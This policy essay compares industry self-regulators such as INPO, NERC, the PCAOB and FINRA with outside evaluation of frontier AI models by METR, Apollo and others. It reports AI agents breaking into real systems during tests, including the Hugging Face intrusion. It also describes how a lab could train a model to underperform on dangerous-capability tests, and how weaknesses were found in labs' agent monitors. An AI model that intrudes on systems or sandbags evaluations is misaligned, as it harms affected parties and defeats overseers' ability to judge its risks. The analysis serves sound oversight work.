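INPO's achievements are hard to measure. The industry's lobby group credits two decades of improvement in safety and reliability jointly to the utilities' own culture, the NRC and INPO, and also to a change in the NRC's methods (NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020)). Plants also earn more when they run without interruptions, so owners would have fixed some problems without INPO.

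The lack of another accident like Three Mile Island is weak evidence that INPO has made reactors safer. If each of 100 reactors had a one-in-5,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would still be about a 40% chance of going 46 years without one. A better test would compare INPO's findings with the NRC's at the same plants, as economists did with state and federal bank examiners, but INPO's secrecy prevents outsiders from doing this. Secrecy may make operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means most of the praise for INPO comes from people in the industry or sympathetic to it.

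### Auditors who reviewed one another

Public companies must have an accounting firm audit their financial statements. After a series of scandals in the 1970s, and with Congress considering a law to regulate auditors, the profession set up its own system of peer review. Every three years, an accounting firm had another firm of its choice review the quality of its work.

The peer review system lost its credibility when the energy company Enron collapsed. In December 2001 Deloitte gave a clean review to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which soon afterwards admitted shredding documents about Enron. The profession had also funded a Public Oversight Board to oversee the reviews, but its trade association withdrew the money after a dispute over the board's authority. That withdrawal shows the danger of industry funding more clearly than anything in FINRA's record, though FINRA's fees, unlike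 the board's funding, are compulsory.

In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Most of its money comes from fees that public companies pay in proportion to their market value, not from auditors. The PCAOB chooses its own inspectors, who cannot be current employees of an audit firm. Each year they visit firms with at least 100 public-company clients, and they visit smaller firms every three years.

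The PCAOB's reports were less useful to the auditors' clients than the peer reviews. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, compared 1,982 peer reviews from 1997 to 2007 with the PCAOB's first 545 inspection reports. They found good reason to think the peer reviewers were lenient. Only 64 reviews, or 3.2%, reached an unfavorable overall verdict, and firms that received one were more likely to switch reviewers. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive to be lenient.

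Yet clients took the rare bad verdicts seriously.

| Peer review verdict | Firms that gained clients over the next year | Firms that lost clients |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable, no weaknesses listed | 17% | 8% |
| Favorable, with weaknesses | 18% | 15% |
| Unfavorable | 6% | 27% |

The number of weaknesses in a PCAOB report had no detectable effect on whether a firm gained or lost clients. The PCAOB seems to have trusted the peer reviews enough to use their verdicts in deciding which firms to inspect first. Among the firms with an earlier peer review, 12% of those it inspected in 2004 had received an unfavorable verdict, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in 2006 or 2007.

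Lennox and Pittman attributed the difference to what each type of report disclosed. A peer review gave an overall verdict and described weaknesses in the firm's quality controls, such as its training and supervision, and clients reacted to both. A PCAOB report lists mistakes in particular audits and gives no overall verdict. By law, the PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Congress could have combined independent inspectors with public verdicts, so the PCAOB's independence did not cause this loss of information.

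The study measured how clients reacted to the reports, not whether audits improved. They may well have, since inspections can improve a firm's work without revealing to the public how bad it had been. An earlier version of Lennox and Pittman's paper concluded that PCAOB inspections played a "remedial role", CFO reported. Lennox and Pittman also cite research by Gunny and Zhang that linked PCAOB findings of accounting violations to lower-quality earnings figures at the firms' clients, but found no such link for peer reviews.

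Peer review continued after 2004, mainly for audits of private companies, but many firms stopped taking part. Those with the worst earlier reviews were the most likely to leave. An optional system can therefore lose the firms that most need inspecting.

The PCAOB is still operating in late 2026, but its new leadership is changing course. It has proposed dropping part of its 2024 quality-control rules, including a requirement for the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its new five-year plan directs enforcement toward misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage (Umesh (2026), *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).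 Careless audits that have not yet cost anyone money might therefore get less attention.

Other changes suggest stricter oversight. Prickett (2026) reported in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* that the PCAOB has created five specialist enforcement units, and it also plans inspections that find problems faster. It is too early to say whether the PCAOB has become more lenient. But auditors did not need to control its budget or its board for the rules on them to loosen, because the SEC, which is itself open to political pressure, appoints the people who write those rules.

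### When self-regulation held up

| | NERC since 2007 | INPO | Auditors' peer review until 2002 | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Electricity users | Nuclear plants | The profession | Mostly public companies |
| Who is in charge | Independent trustees, but the industry votes on standards | The industry | The profession | Members appointed by the SEC |
| What the government can do | Order a standard, reject it or penalize a company itself | Inspect and close plants itself | Pass a new law | Appoint the board and approve its budget and rules |
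| How visible failure is | Very, once the lights go out | Very for an accident, little for a near miss | Often hidden for years | Often hidden for years |
| What happened | Few spreading blackouts, but long delays over cold weather | Good reputation, few public data | Lost credibility after Enron | Independent inspections, less informative reports |

Self-regulation seems to work better when a government agency can act without the industry's consent. NERC is the best evidence, because the same industry did more once FERC could give it orders. FERC's threat was still weak when FERC did not use it, as with cold weather before 2021, and the industry had several chances to delay because FERC could not write a standard itself. The NRC has more direct power over nuclear plants. The auditors faced little beyond the possibility of a new law. That possibility helped create peer review in the 1970s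 but did not keep it strict.

Self-regulation also works better when one company's failure hurts the others. Nuclear operators could all lose from a single accident, whereas Andersen's surviving rivals could take on its clients. But shared losses were not enough to make self-regulation work in electricity before 2003, because a utility that spent less on prevention kept all of the savings while its neighbors bore much of the risk.

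The make-up of the board is by itself a poor guide to how well a self-regulator works. INPO has a good reputation under industry control, while NERC, with independent trustees, went a decade without a cold-weather standard. It may matter more whether members can choose their inspector, withhold money or vote down a particular rule. Auditors could do the first two and power companies the third, and some members used each of these powers.

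In all three industries, reform came only after a visible failure. Three Mile Island led to INPO, the 2003 blackout to compulsory standards and Enron to the PCAOB. Even then, the electricity industry was better at preventing a repeat of the last blackout than at preparing for a different kind.

These conditions are hypotheses, because four arrangements that differ in at least five ways cannot show which difference mattered. The industries also differ in size. INPO had 27 members when the NRC described it, few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, while NERC's standards have usually covered 1,200 to 1,400 organizations. The choice of cases is also biased, because people study those with a famous disaster or an unusual reputation for success. They would be unlikely to study an SRO that did a mediocre job for decades without a scandal.

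## How independent outside testing of AI models has been so far

Nobody has built a self-regulatory organization for AI, but outside evaluators already test frontier models by agreement with the labs. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR and other private evaluators cannot compel a lab to cooperate. They need access to a lab's models and information about how it builds and uses them, and some also accept money or free computing from the lab. A lab that disliked an evaluator's findings could withhold any of these.

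Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators in 2026. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that questions remained about the science and the field's independence.

### Access and information

In September, METR (2026) described its assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, could do AI research. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with the model's reasoning visible. In one, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. METR had ten business days for these tests, while Hassabis's plan would give testers at least 30 days.

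Even with more time to test a model, outside evaluators would still need information about how the lab trained it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned during training to do well on such tests. An evaluator who knows little about the training cannot easily rule this out.

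Evaluators also have to trust what a lab tells them. METR received redacted and unredacted drafts for its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). METR acknowledged at the time that it had assumed Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

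Some later work relied less on a lab's answers. METR staff spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI, which later signed the September accord, did not take part.

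Access increased again in October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six people. Such embedded evaluators can observe a model during training and question the staff who make decisions about it.

Outside scrutiny can help before an evaluator reaches any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar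 severity.

Outside testers can also cause harm, which gives labs a legitimate reason to limit access. The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four incidents, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. METR had two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. Its policy on confidential information has six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

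### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. Donations provide nearly all its income, and it also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, according to METR's description of its funding. But it accepts a significant number of free tokens, the units of text by which labs charge for the use of their models. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

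METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. With that money, it could probably buy many of its own tokens if a lab stopped providing them. But it could not buy access to an unreleased model, so a lab has more leverage over METR through access than through tokens.

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still have donors with a conflict of interest, such as investors in the lab. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. Jaan Tallinn, that fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested. This is a much weaker link than a fee from Anthropic, because METR has many donors and none of them needs a favorable report to sell a product.

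Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and generally asks clients for the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out several safeguards. Apollo refuses work if the payment depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a lab stay out of evaluations of that lab. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its nonprofit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose.

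These rules prevent a lab from openly paying for a good result. But a lab could still hire someone else next time, as the factories in Gujarat could, so Apollo has some reason to avoid upsetting its clients.

In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

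Accenture depends less on Anthropic than a small evaluator would. Anthropic's $1 billion comes to $200 million a year. Even if Accenture received all of it, that would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a report that frightened customers away from AI could cost it far more than its evaluation fees.

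The UK AI Security Institute avoids this problem because it is part of the British government, which funds it. It describes its tests as a secondary check, does not certify models as safe, and leaves decisions about release to the developers. It also works with the industry in other ways, including through the Alignment Project, a research fund it launched in 2025 that has Anthropic as a partner. The institute's public account of an incident during its tests of Claude Mythos 5 suggests that a government tester can publish results that embarrass both a lab and itself.

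### Control over what evaluators publish

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the labs what it found. The terms METR works under have improved since then, but they still varied widely in the autumn of 2026, even with the same company.

| METR's work on Anthropic | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
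| Assessment of Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Company data, an interview and a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
| Review of misalignment risk, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or remove any part |
| Review of risks from automated research, November 5 | Private risk report and extensive other company data | Could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

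The October review is the best evidence that an evaluator can be frank despite these restrictions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models had been low in July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic removed nothing from the review. After the company commented, METR made minor wording changes and an improvement to its methodology but kept its conclusions.

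The same review shows how much the public has to take on trust. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That was useful for readers to know, but they could not judge how much weaker it was, and nobody outside the two organizations could check whether METR had been too generous or too harsh.

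A lab's right to veto publication also makes the published reviews a biased sample. If a lab commissions ten reviews and blocks the two most critical, the public sees eight fairly favorable ones, each of which may be honest. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a METR review, but if it had, the public might not know.

The November terms partly solve this problem, because readers can learn that something is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but again disagreed with the company, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

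Another safeguard is to publish successive versions of a review. In March, METR (2026) released reviews of two versions of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. In May, METR (2026) did the same for a review of Anthropic's report on automated research. Readers could see whether METR had softened its criticism after talking to the company or the company had changed its report.

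### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed that day, in a revised version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. The funding became widely known in January 2025, and some mathematicians who had written problems complained that nobody had told them about it.

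OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch held back for checking. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

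When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the result is not evidence of cheating. But the secrecy made OpenAI's original score harder to trust, even if OpenAI kept its promise.

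An evaluator that shares its test questions with a lab risks undermining the test, whether or not the lab is paying for it. A lab may want a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a biological weapon, because a high score could delay the release. If the lab knew the questions, it could train the model to do badly on them and leave the dangerous ability largely intact.

Epoch AI now relies mostly on donors. Its *Funders* page lists at least $34.6 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization, including $22.7 million in October 2026. One grant of $70,000 went to FrontierMath two months after the dispute. Donor funding makes Epoch less dependent on the labs but heavily dependent on Coefficient Giving.

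### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need a lab's employees to speak freely to them. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

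ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives conflicting accounts from OpenAI and the researchers of why they were fired. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

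EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the firings as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the messages at issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers revealed confidential information. A company can legitimately use its confidentiality rules to punish an employee who leaks trade secrets to an evaluator, but it can also misuse them against one who was merely too candid.

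The dismissals could make testing less independent even if OpenAI's account is right. The researchers feared that the company's statements had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who does not know which conversations with METR are safe may say less in all of them. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would reduce that risk, unless the lab could interpret the rule as it liked.

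### Staff who move between labs and evaluators

Korbak and Balesni had themselves worked for outside testers. When they led a 2025 paper on monitoring the reasoning of AI models, Korbak worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. People also move from AI companies to outside testers. Elizabeth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

Staff ties between outside evaluators and the labs are hard to avoid because few people have the skills to do the testing. The labs' arguments about safety increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Elizabeth Barnes has explained that METR therefore has to compete directly with the labs for the people it hires. An evaluator that refused to hire anyone with lab experience might be more independent, but it would also be easier to fool.

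Past and future jobs create different conflicts. A former lab employee may still own shares in the lab or have friends there, and a testing organization can respond by requiring them to sell the shares or keeping them out of certain cases. Evaluators who hope to work at a lab later are harder to identify. That hope might even make them tougher, as it may have done with some SEC lawyers, since a lab may want to hire whoever found the most serious flaws in its models. But a few labs dominate the market for these skills, so an evaluator who upsets one lab could lose a larger share of their possible employers than a lawyer who upsets one firm.

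The US government's own tester, CAISI, shows that tax funding does not settle these questions. Kahn reported that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead the center, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Nobody gave a reason, but Kahn wrote that CAISI was believed to have lost influence in an administration struggle over who should lead on AI policy. Arvind Raman, who directs the government's standards agency, took over temporarily.

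Burns's former job was a conflict of interest. Apollo's solution, keeping the person out of particular evaluations, would work less well for the head of an agency that tests only a few labs, because the head would have to stay out of much of its work. But an administration can use a past employer as an excuse to remove someone it dislikes. The published facts do not show which mattered more in Burns's case.

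Fall's resignation is weaker evidence of political pressure, because people leave jobs for many reasons. Neither change of leadership shows that politics altered a test result. But CAISI lost two leaders within months even though it does not depend on the labs for its budget.

### Proposals for independent auditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably meet the financial condition because of its size. The operational condition is harder to meet, since even METR can see a lab's unreleased models only with the lab's permission. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Using several evaluators makes it easier to notice an unusually lenient one, provided they examine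 the same questions.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. It makes exceptions, for instance if a company cannot find a suitable evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. A company might try to exploit either exception, so the effect of the commitment depends heavily on how strictly the EU's AI Office interprets them.

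Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits standard. AVERI develops standards but does not carry out audits, so it has no audit clients to please. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside tests that labs already allow, and the highest would be thorough enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Labeling audits by level would help the public distinguish a review based on a single company report from one based on months inside a lab.

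AVERI also hopes that insurers and investors will demand audits, which would give labs a commercial reason to accept them. An insurer that has to pay for an accident has more reason than the lab to want a strict audit. But insurers, like the labs, would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. Reformers also disagree on what independence requires. AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier labs, excluding executives, whereas METR refuses donations from the labs' employees.

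Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditing. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that other researchers can examine it.

Her objection also matters for leniency, because AI evaluators, like examiners rating a bank's management, must currently rely on judgment for many of their most important conclusions. A lenient evaluator could therefore reach a favorable verdict without breaking any recognized rule, and a strict one would struggle to prove the verdict wrong.

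### What a few cases can show

METR's criticism of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions about a lab that controls its access, but not how often evaluators hold back. METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and a lab that repeatedly invites such reviews may be unusually willing to accept criticism. The results might differ at a lab that gave evaluators access only because a law or an accord required it.

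No published study appears to have measured whether evaluators paid by labs are more lenient than those with independent funding. METR and Apollo ask different questions and use different methods, so comparing their reports would not be enough to tell. A fair test would give two teams the same access to the same model, with the lab paying one team and a neutral fund paying the other. Neither team would see the other's verdict before reaching its own.

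Even this experiment would need many models. Suppose the labs released 30 models in a year and each team passed or failed every one. If the paid team wrongly passed 29% and the independent team 5%, the rates of false reports in Gujarat, the chance of detecting the difference would be roughly three in four. If the rates were 15% and 5%, the chance would fall to about one in four. A year of testing could miss a bias large enough to let three extra dangerous models through.

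## Which conflicts would carry over to AI, and what design could prevent

On most points of comparison, an AI standards body would have a stronger conflict of interest than FINRA has.

| Feature | FINRA | AI standards body | Conflict in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payers | About 3,200 brokerages | Five to a dozen labs | Stronger, especially while membership is voluntary |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly the members' customers | Customers, and people who never used the model | Stronger |
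| Warning before a disaster | Often complaints and smaller losses | Incidents for some dangers, perhaps nothing for others | Unknown |
| Supply of independent experts | Many lawyers, accountants and former brokers | Few, and the labs compete for them | Stronger |
| Shares that members own in one another | Little effect among thousands of firms | Google has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI | Stronger |
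| Pressure over release dates | Low, because FINRA mostly examines firms afterwards | High, because the body would test models before release | Stronger |
| Supervising agency's technical skill | The SEC knows the securities business | Agencies have few people who can test models | Stronger, because the outside check is weaker |
| Ease of watching the members | Low | High | Weaker |

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy thought that a body funded by only a handful of labs would be especially open to capture, as he wrote in the Washington Examiner. Even with compulsory membership, a few labs could coordinate easily, because five chief executives can agree on a common position in one call, without the committees and elections that 3,200 brokerages need.

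People harmed by a lenient AI regulator might also be less likely to complain. Investors who lose money often complain to FINRA, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never learn that an AI model helped the attacker.

Nobody knows whether lenient oversight of AI would cause small failures before a large one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI told both the public and the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. If a body kept passing models that did such things, outsiders would probably notice. But a model that can help design a pathogen might cause no smaller incidents first. In a discussion of the plan on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Kate Klonick brought up thalidomide, a nausea drug that seemed safe until women who had taken it while pregnant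 had babies with birth defects.

On the same podcast, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, said that the labs hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no credible ones outside. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) compared pay of $1.5 million for a researcher at a lab with $150,000 in government. An evaluator who could earn ten times as much at a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with the labs.

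The argument that rival labs will keep each other honest is weaker when they own shares in one another. Suppose Lab A owns 15% of Lab B, and a strict ruling would cut B's value by $2 billion and bring A $200 million in new business. A would want the strict ruling if it owned no shares, but its stake would lose $300 million, leaving it $100 million worse off overall, so it would prefer leniency.

Release dates would put the body under a kind of pressure that FINRA rarely faces. If a new model would earn a lab an extra $300 million a month, one more month of testing could cost the lab more than the body spends in a year. In his April article, Thomas wrote that OpenAI had responded to competition by spending less time on safety tests before release. Compulsory tests would reduce this pressure, because rivals would have to wait too. But a lab whose model had done badly in the tests would still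 want a quick approval.

The supervising agency would also find it harder to second-guess the body. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the labs' safeguards. CAISI has some of the necessary expertise, but much of its technical staff had left, according to The Korea Times article. In the economic model of a government threat, the threat does less to deter a self-regulator from leniency when inspections are expensive for the agency.

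### Thomas's board and what a majority is worth

Thomas calls the board's make-up perhaps the most important design choice. In his July design, independent governors, the equivalent of FINRA's public governors, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. This majority is meant to stop the labs from controlling votes, directly or through blocs of companies that own shares in one another. It would also help the board resist a supervising agency with political motives. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

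Thomas originally wanted to give every lab a seat. In July he proposed instead that the labs elect their governors together, so that no single lab could easily push rules that mainly hurt its rivals. He accepted that each founding lab might need its own seat at first for political reasons.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates for independent governor, who would each need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects. Requiring both majorities would serve that aim and stop either group from filling the board with its allies.

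But it would give the industry more power over the independent seats than FINRA does. At FINRA, the twelve public governors can outvote the ten industry governors on an appointment. With FINRA's current numbers, a candidate would instead need votes from six industry governors and seven independent ones, so five industry governors could block anyone. Independent governors who wanted a second term would also need the labs' votes again, which would give them a reason not to upset the labs. Limiting them to a single long term would remove that reason.

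Empty seats are a more serious problem. If three independent governors left and the industry governors rejected every replacement, the board would have nine independent governors and ten from the industry, so the labs would gain a majority without changing any rule. Thomas does not say how the body would handle such a deadlock. The terms in FINRA's election notice suggest a partial solution, since they let a governor stay until a successor qualifies, but that would not help if a governor resigned or died. The law could let the supervising agency fill any independent seat that stayed empty for 90 days.

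A public majority on the board may not last. FINRA requested an industry majority while public governors still outnumbered industry governors. Requiring the independent governors to consent to any such request would not be enough to protect the majority, because they might agree.

The labs could also keep trying to remove the requirement for an independent majority on the board. Suppose that every four years an AI body asked its supervising agency to drop the requirement, and each request had a 10% chance of success. The chance that one of the five requests over 20 years would succeed is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A board with an industry majority would then have little reason to ask for the requirement back.

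Congress could make the majority more durable by writing it into the law that creates the body. Labs that wanted to change it would then have to persuade Congress instead of one agency. Hoefer's five-year expiry date would partly undo this protection, because labs that found the body too strict would only need Congress not to renew it.

Even a permanent majority would have limits. In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities gradually change. Duffy added on the podcast that public and industry representatives may want the same thing. Her example, a state that depends on a particular industry, fits FINRA poorly because FINRA's public governors do not represent states, but her general point is sound. A governor who sits on the board of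 a company that relies on a lab's models may want the lab's next release to go ahead even if they own no shares in the lab.

A majority also helps only with decisions that reach the board. Under Thomas's plan, technical staff would draft the rules and enforcement staff would test models and audit labs, so the governors might never hear about a test that staff chose not to run.

### A levy on computing and a supervising agency that can act

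Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. In April he wanted the labs to pay fees directly. The levy addresses the risk of depending on fees from a few labs, because a lab angry about a test result would have no fee to withhold. It would also raise money from foreign models run on American computers.

The levy need not be large. If providers' annual revenue from the computing it covered were $300 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million. That would pay for 200 engineers at $1 million a year, the benchmark Thomas uses, and leave $100 million. He wants Congress to set a minimum and a maximum rate so that the board could neither underfund the body nor let it grow without limit. The minimum matters more for preventing leniency, because without it a board that wanted fewer tests could approve a small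 budget.

The levy would only partly separate the payers from the labs, because the largest American cloud providers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all develop AI models and have invested in frontier labs. They could not withhold the levy, but they could lobby for a low maximum rate. Congress would also have to apply the levy to computing that companies use themselves. If it covered only sales to outside customers, Google could train a model in its own data centers without paying the levy.

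Labs also have leverage besides money, because they can delay providing a model or its training records. The CFR proposal would put multiyear funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, in the same agreement, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. Such an agreement could specify what a lab must hand over and when, but it could not make employees volunteer a problem that the evaluators had not thought to ask about.

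A supervising agency that can write rules itself is the remedy for a body that writes too few. Thomas combines two existing powers. The agency could order a rule on a given subject by a deadline, as FERC can with electricity standards, and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate, as the SEC can with FINRA. This combination might have shortened the later delays over cold-weather standards, but not the decade in which FERC ordered nothing. An agency with little technical skill might also accept an inadequate rule because it could not recognize the rule's flaws.

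Thomas wants to limit this power too, since a politically motivated agency could misuse it. The agency could edit rules only on a fixed list of subjects, and it would have to take public comments and give reasons. Courts could settle disputes. Each of these limits makes political interference harder but also gives a lab another way to delay a rule it dislikes. If a court case takes a year and labs release new models every few months, several models could come out before the rule took effect.

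Under concurrent enforcement, the government could act directly against a lab even when the body did not, which addresses leniency in individual cases. Thomas expects the body to carry out most examinations and impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model, while the agency focuses on major violations and can suspend a model after release. The law would also require the body to enforce its rules, and the agency could punish it for failing to.

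The agency can only act on violations it knows about. If the body's staff did most of the testing, they would decide what the agency saw. The law could require them to send the agency every result, including those for models that passed, and let the agency join a random sample of tests. Bank examiners' ratings became more lenient after federal and state examiners stopped overseeing each bank together, which suggests that the agency's presence would help keep the testers strict.

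Two smaller parts of Thomas's design would make it harder for a lab to avoid scrutiny. Models used only internally would also have to pass the tests, which answers Eli Tyre's worry about labs that never release their best models. The supervising agency would decide which companies count as frontier developers, and Hoefer agrees that members should not make that decision. Thomas would start with models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, although he concedes that this measures training scale, not what a model can do. A dangerous model just below the threshold would escape scrutiny at first, unless the agency used its power to designate individual cases.

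He would also have each lab appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the body to sign off on tests. An officer who approved a false report could lose the license, and one who upset an employer could take it to another lab. The officers would have a direct line to the board. This might have helped someone like Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR. But a license doesn't guarantee a new job, and there are only a few labs to choose from, so an officer might still keep quiet.

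### Evaluators, shares, job moves and published results

Thomas says less about who would test each model. The Gujarat experiment suggests that assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund could help, although it tested both changes together with re-checks, so the effect of each is unclear. An AI body could license several teams, pick one at random for each model, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests. If the first team had falsified ten results, the chance of catching at least one would be about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Repeating only 2% of the tests would lower the chance to about 18%.

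Random assignment would prevent a lab from choosing a lenient team. It would do little about a bias that all the teams shared, such as the hope of working at a lab. It also requires several qualified teams, which may not exist for every risk. For example, the country might have only one team that could competently test a model for biological risks.

Limits on shareholdings are easier to enforce. The body could ban its evaluators and governors from owning shares in any lab or in any company with a large stake in one. The ban would need to cover those companies because a Google shareholder would gain from a favorable verdict on Anthropic. A sensible ban would exempt broad index funds, since Google, Microsoft and Nvidia make up a large part of the American stock market and most people's retirement savings depend on them a little.

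Job moves are harder to restrict without losing good people. A FINRA announcement about its board on Business Wire profiles Dan Gallagher, a former SEC commissioner who became Robinhood's chief legal officer. FINRA fined Robinhood $26 million in 2025, so such connections do not guarantee leniency. Requiring evaluators to wait a year before joining a lab they had tested would still make it harder for the lab to reward them.

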